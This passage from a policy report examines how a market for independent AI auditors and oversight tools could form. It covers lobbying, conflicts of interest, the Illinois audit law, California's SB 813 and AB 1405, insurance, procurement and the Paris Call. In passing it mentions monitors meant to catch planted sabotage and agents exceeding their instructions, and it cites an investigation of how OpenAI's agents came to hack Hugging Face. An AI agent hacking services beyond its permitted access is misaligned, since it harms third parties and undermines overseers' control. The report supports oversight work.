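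AVERI lobbies more directly for audits. The AI Evaluator Forum acts somewhat like a trade body, but developers could meet its call for embedded evaluators without a new law. Fathom, a nonprofit that Kahn lists among AVERI's donors, went further and backed a bill, California's SB 813. It would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The bill did not pass in 2025.

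There is little public record of commercial assurance firms campaigning for strict rules on frontier developers. Most of their customers use AI rather than develop it, so such rules would bring the firms little work. Accenture could gain from compulsory assessments, but it does not need them the way Engelhard's exhaust business needed the 1970 standards.

A company with more to gain from a mandate may also weaken the case for it by supporting it. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits of frontier developers. The advocacy arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards. Critics said Gray Swan could profit from the audits, and Hendrycks gave up his shares in the company. The governor vetoed the bill that September for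 other reasons.

Catalyst makers had the same conflict of interest, but the EPA could check their claims against test results. A regulator cannot check a proposed AI audit as easily, so it has to pay more attention to who is recommending it. Many assessors have responded by staying nonprofit, which makes them more credible but gives them less to spend. American charities also can do only limited lobbying and may not support political candidates.

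Developers and their investors can spend far more on politics than any assessor can. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards. That was more than two and a half times what AVERI had raised in total by its launch. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These sums are not directly comparable with AVERI's, since AVERI spends much of its money on research.

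Not all AI developers lobby against regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a California AI safety law, than the one that passed. But Anthropic also drafted a federal bill that, according to Mowshowitz, would have overridden a significant part of state law. GM was a similarly mixed ally of the catalyst makers in 1973. If assessors leave lobbying to a friendly developer, the resulting rules will suit that developer.

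### What would protect an assessor?

A legal right of access would do the most to let assessors contradict developers. If a regulator decided which assessors could examine a model, a developer could not punish criticism by refusing access to its next model. The right would have to cover future models and internal records as well as products already on sale. It should also let the regulator read any evidence that a developer removes from a public report. Competitors would not see trade secrets, but the regulator could check the assessor's conclusions, as the EPA did when it subpoenaed test data.

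A ban on retaliation would help less by itself, because retaliation is hard to prove, as the EPA found when it investigated Chrysler's treatment of Engelhard. Financial regulation has a more practical rule. A company listed in the United States must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would make it embarrassing to drop a critical assessor, without requiring anyone to prove why the developer did it. It would also end the silent exits that METR allowed in early 2026.

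Brundage and colleagues propose further safeguards, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and a mandatory waiting period for people moving between developers and assessors. The waiting period would make assessors more independent, but it could worsen the shortage of staff, since many suitable recruits work for developers. Legal protection for good-faith research would help assessors who have no contract with a developer and must break its terms of use to test its safeguards.

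Compulsory access also has a drawback. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, including conversations with researchers who could explain what the numbers meant. A law can make a developer hand over its records, but it cannot easily make the staff help in this way.

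## What could create a market for independent AI oversight?

Laws, government contracts, insurance and developers' own promises could bring outside assessors and toolmakers more business. Of these, the law advanced the most in 2026, when Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. But most of the new rules would create demand for checks on what developers already do, and few would reward anyone for inventing a better oversight tool.

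### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and DLA Piper (2026) described it that month as the only American AI law to require a third-party audit. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

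Each developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its own plan for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. Once a year an outside auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own plan. The auditor also describes any serious departures and assesses the developer's internal controls.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor faces the usual pressure to be lenient.

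The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An audit that offers moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so skipping the first one could save a developer as much as the fine would cost. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, particularly for OpenAI and Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill.

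### What other laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a similar framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to use any. A draft would have required annual audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), but the final law left them out. New York's frontier AI law does not require audits either, according to Latham & Watkins.

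In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", assessors that the state recognises as experts in AI risk. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

The signed law also drops most of the protection from lawsuits that an early version offered certified developers. Under that version, a court would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The signed law only allows a court to take an audit into account. Developers will find it harder to use a lenient certificate to protect themselves from lawsuits, but they also have less reason to seek a certificate at all.

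The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling the audits the law covers must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards more required audits.

A federal proposal goes further than Illinois. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would judge both whether the developer's safety plan was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. But the draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced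 in House* (2026) reported that House members introduced a separate bill in July, based on the draft, that also proposed audits. An assessor deciding whether to hire staff for 2028 therefore cannot be sure which rules will apply.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attack, but lets developers do this themselves. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

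| Rule | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | An independent audit every year | Signed; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | A description of how the developer uses outside assessors | In force |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for verification bodies, which nobody has to hire | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
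| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | Signed; compulsory from January 2029 |
| Great American AI Act | A licensed verifier twice a year | Proposed in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation by the developer or an outsider | In force |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Voluntary |

### Paying for audits and paying for better tools

An audit duty like the one in Illinois creates work for assessors, but it is not a technology-forcing mandate, because a developer can comply by using its existing oversight methods and describing them accurately. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the law moves from documenting safety processes to showing that they work as intended. An audit of this kind could reveal that a developer never switched on a monitor, but a developer that planned only modest oversight could still pass.

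A rule would create demand for better tools only if it required a result that current tools cannot reach. Suppose a law required a developer's monitor to catch 95% of the sabotage attempts that an outside tester planted, while wrongly flagging no more than one in 1,000 harmless actions. If developers' own monitors caught only 80%, a company whose monitor met the standard could sell it to them. The limit on false alarms matters because somebody would have to check them. Even within the limit, a developer whose agents took a million harmless actions a day could get 1,000 false alarms a day.

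No law sets a standard like this, and a good one would be hard to write. Planted sabotage may not resemble what a capable model would actually do, and developers could tune their monitors to the test. A developer could also improve its own monitor instead of buying one from an independent supplier, much as automakers met California's 1966 exhaust standard without the suppliers' converters.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something closer to a technology-forcing mandate in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his call for powerful models to undergo mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Developers would then have a strong reason to buy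 tools that would help their models pass.

Audits could still help toolmakers indirectly. An assessor that examines several developers can learn which monitors fail and why. But it may have to keep those lessons confidential, and a ban on financial interests could stop it from auditing a developer that buys its tools. Apollo, which does assessments and makes tools, might have to choose between the two for each client.

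### Government contracts

Governments can require outside assessment as a condition of buying AI, without passing a law that covers every developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with the strictest conditions for uses such as health and defence. The US government used its purchasing in a similar way in the 1980s, when it ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with airbags.

Federal AI contracts are large enough to cover the cost of outside audits. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A $1 million audit would cost 0.5% of a $200 million contract. But outside audits are not yet a normal condition of such purchases. An April 2025 White House memorandum required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, but not to hire an outside assessor.

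Besides an audit, a buyer can ask for a better product. A defence ministry could specify how reliably a monitor must stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, and pay more for one that did better. This would reward toolmakers directly. But a government in a hurry to use AI may drop the condition, because enforcing it means giving up or delaying a product the government wants.

### Insurance

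An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to find out how likely they are. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, so its customers paid for inspections through their premiums. Insurers could run a similar business for AI, and a few have started to.

Munich Re has sold insurance against poorly performing AI since 2018 and examines a model before insuring it. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and it also requires an assessment first. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI agents alongside its own safety standard. These policies mostly cover problems with particular products and uses, such as a customer-service chatbot giving wrong answers, rather than the risk that a frontier developer loses control of a model.

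Insurance cover for frontier developers is much smaller than the possible losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. The Illinois bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. AI insurers also have little past data for pricing catastrophe cover, whereas boiler insurers could learn from frequent explosions.

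Insurance discounts might cover the cost of a basic audit. Suppose a developer buys $300 million of cover for a premium of 2%, or $6 million a year, and the insurer takes 10% off for a good audit. The developer saves $600,000, which is enough for a basic audit, at $300,000 to $600,000, but not for a moderate one. The premium and discount are invented, but a larger audit would need either a bigger discount or much more cover.

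Insurers may also decline to cover AI risks. In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject such requests quickly, because companies that know their ordinary policies exclude AI have a reason to buy separate cover. They also suggest that governments buy from frontier developers only if they have explicit cover for AI risks. That would create demand for insurance, and for audits if insurers asked for them.

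### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

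The developers promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside assessors, so they could keep the promise without changing anything. The promise might matter more for Mistral, which had been less consistent about outside testing, but Mistral can still decide what is appropriate.

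The Paris declaration sets no deadline, budget or penalty, and the French group CeSIA said it was too weak. It calls for much less than the mandatory testing of frontier AI that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

The signatories also agreed to create a public collection of evaluation material, which could include testing tools. Free tools like Petri would help new assessors but make it harder for a company to sell similar ones.

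### Who moves first?

Suppliers have little reason to invest in meeting a rule that may never exist, while legislators hesitate to require something that nobody sells. For example, four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed AB 1405, one of California's audit bills. In their letter, they called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits.

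The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that legislators had failed to pass audit requirements mainly because nobody had settled who could audit and by what standards. SB 813 was meant to help settle that, but TechNet also opposed it, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. Their new objections had some merit. TechNet warned of conflicting state rules, and the Chamber doubted that a seven-member commission could set standards for every use of AI. The final law dropped the commission and gave the work to an existing agency, advised by working groups. Still, an industry can postpone audits for a long time by opposing them because there are no recognised auditors, and then opposing a plan to recognise some.

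Toolmakers face the same problem with more money at stake. Imagine that a new monitor costs $50 million to develop and would earn $150 million if a law required something like it, but nothing otherwise. The investment makes sense only if the chance of the law passing is above one third. If legislators wait for a finished product before passing the law, the toolmaker will put the chance below one third and won't develop the monitor, so the law won't pass.

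Congress got around this in 1970 by setting the emission deadline first, and Corning started building its factory before it had a finished product. But a deadline only helps while suppliers expect it to hold.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is a conditional rule like California's 1963 exhaust law, which inventors could bring into force by developing devices that met its standard. A legislature could similarly require AI monitors to reach a set level of performance once two outside products had done so. The weakness, as in California, is that the inventors may not get the sales. Developers could probably copy a software method faster than automakers could redesign an engine.

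A prize would pay the inventor even if developers then built their own versions. An advance purchase goes further by promising to buy a product that meets a set standard. In 2009 governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to build more capacity. Those vaccines were already close to completion, so the example is better evidence that advance purchases can help scale up a working monitor than that they can help invent one. Prizes and advance purchases also both need a test that a bad product cannot pass.

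A schedule of rising requirements may be enough to create a market for assessors. Brundage and colleagues recommend basic audits for all frontier developers, moderate ones soon for the leaders, and trials of the most demanding levels before anyone requires them. Assessors could then hire and train people for work they knew was coming. Illinois allows about 18 months between the governor signing the law and the audit requirement taking effect. Anthropic proposed only six months in a June 2026 policy framework, which would bring scrutiny sooner but favour the few assessors that already exist. The same framework suggests government money or pooled funding for evaluators, including new ones.

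Britain has started by trying to improve the quality of assurance. In its 2025 roadmap the UK government compared three approaches:

- **Professional certification or registration** would show that an individual assessor had the right skills.
- **Process certification** would approve a particular method, such as a bias audit.
- **Accreditation** would show that a whole firm was competent and impartial.

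The government chose to begin with the profession, and asked a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a list of skills and an account of what information assessors need. Auditors might be the first to get their own certificate, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field. The government judged the market too young for the other two approaches. Certifying a method could suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not, and would make the method harder to change. Security certification under the international Common Criteria scheme took an average of six months to a year, and a frontier developer may replace its model in that time.

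The roadmap's £11 million innovation fund comes closer to rewarding invention, though it is only about a sixth of the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. The roadmap does not require any developer to buy assurance, so better-qualified British assessors could still have too few frontier developers as clients.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Critics worry that audit laws will lead to box-ticking. In Illinois, the auditor judges a developer against a plan the developer wrote, so a vague plan is easier to follow than an ambitious one. Publishing the report makes vague plans less attractive, because outsiders can see how little the developer has promised. The federal draft would provide a stronger safeguard by having the auditor judge the plan itself. Anthropic's framework would also require evaluators to state publicly whether they disagreed with a developer's risk ratings.

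The shortage of qualified people is a serious objection to thorough audits, but a weaker one to the Illinois law. If ten developers each needed one team of six, the audits would occupy 60 people, well within the existing specialist workforce. Ordinary auditors can do the part of the work that concerns management and record-keeping. But compulsory audits could draw specialists away from research on better methods, since the same people do both.

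Registration could make the shortage worse if it is expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), estimated that the scheme in a 2025 version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors covered all of that equally through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this more easily than a small nonprofit. The state could avoid this problem by charging auditors according to their size or paying part of the cost itself.

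Letting outsiders see a developer's secrets also creates a security risk. The Illinois bill lets developers keep sensitive material on their own premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions against theft are reasonable, but a developer could also use them to slow an auditor down. The bill also lets developers remove sensitive details from the published report, and it gives state officials a redacted copy. The developer must keep the full version and explain the removals as far as security allows, but officials who see only the redacted copy cannot fully check the auditor's reasoning.

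The $500 million revenue threshold spares smaller developers the cost of an audit. A $600,000 audit would cost a company just above the threshold 0.12% of its revenue. However, the threshold also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Developers that work in several states could face duplicate audits, though they could satisfy the Illinois bill by complying with an equivalent federal law, and SB 813 requires California's agency to reuse existing audits where practicable.

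An audit may require paying for access to the developer's models as well as the auditor's fee. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An entire basic audit might cost that much. An audit law that made assessors pay for this access would favour large firms. If the law instead relied on developers to provide it voluntarily, they could limit how much testing gets done. Requiring developers to provide an amount of computing power set by a regulator would avoid both problems.
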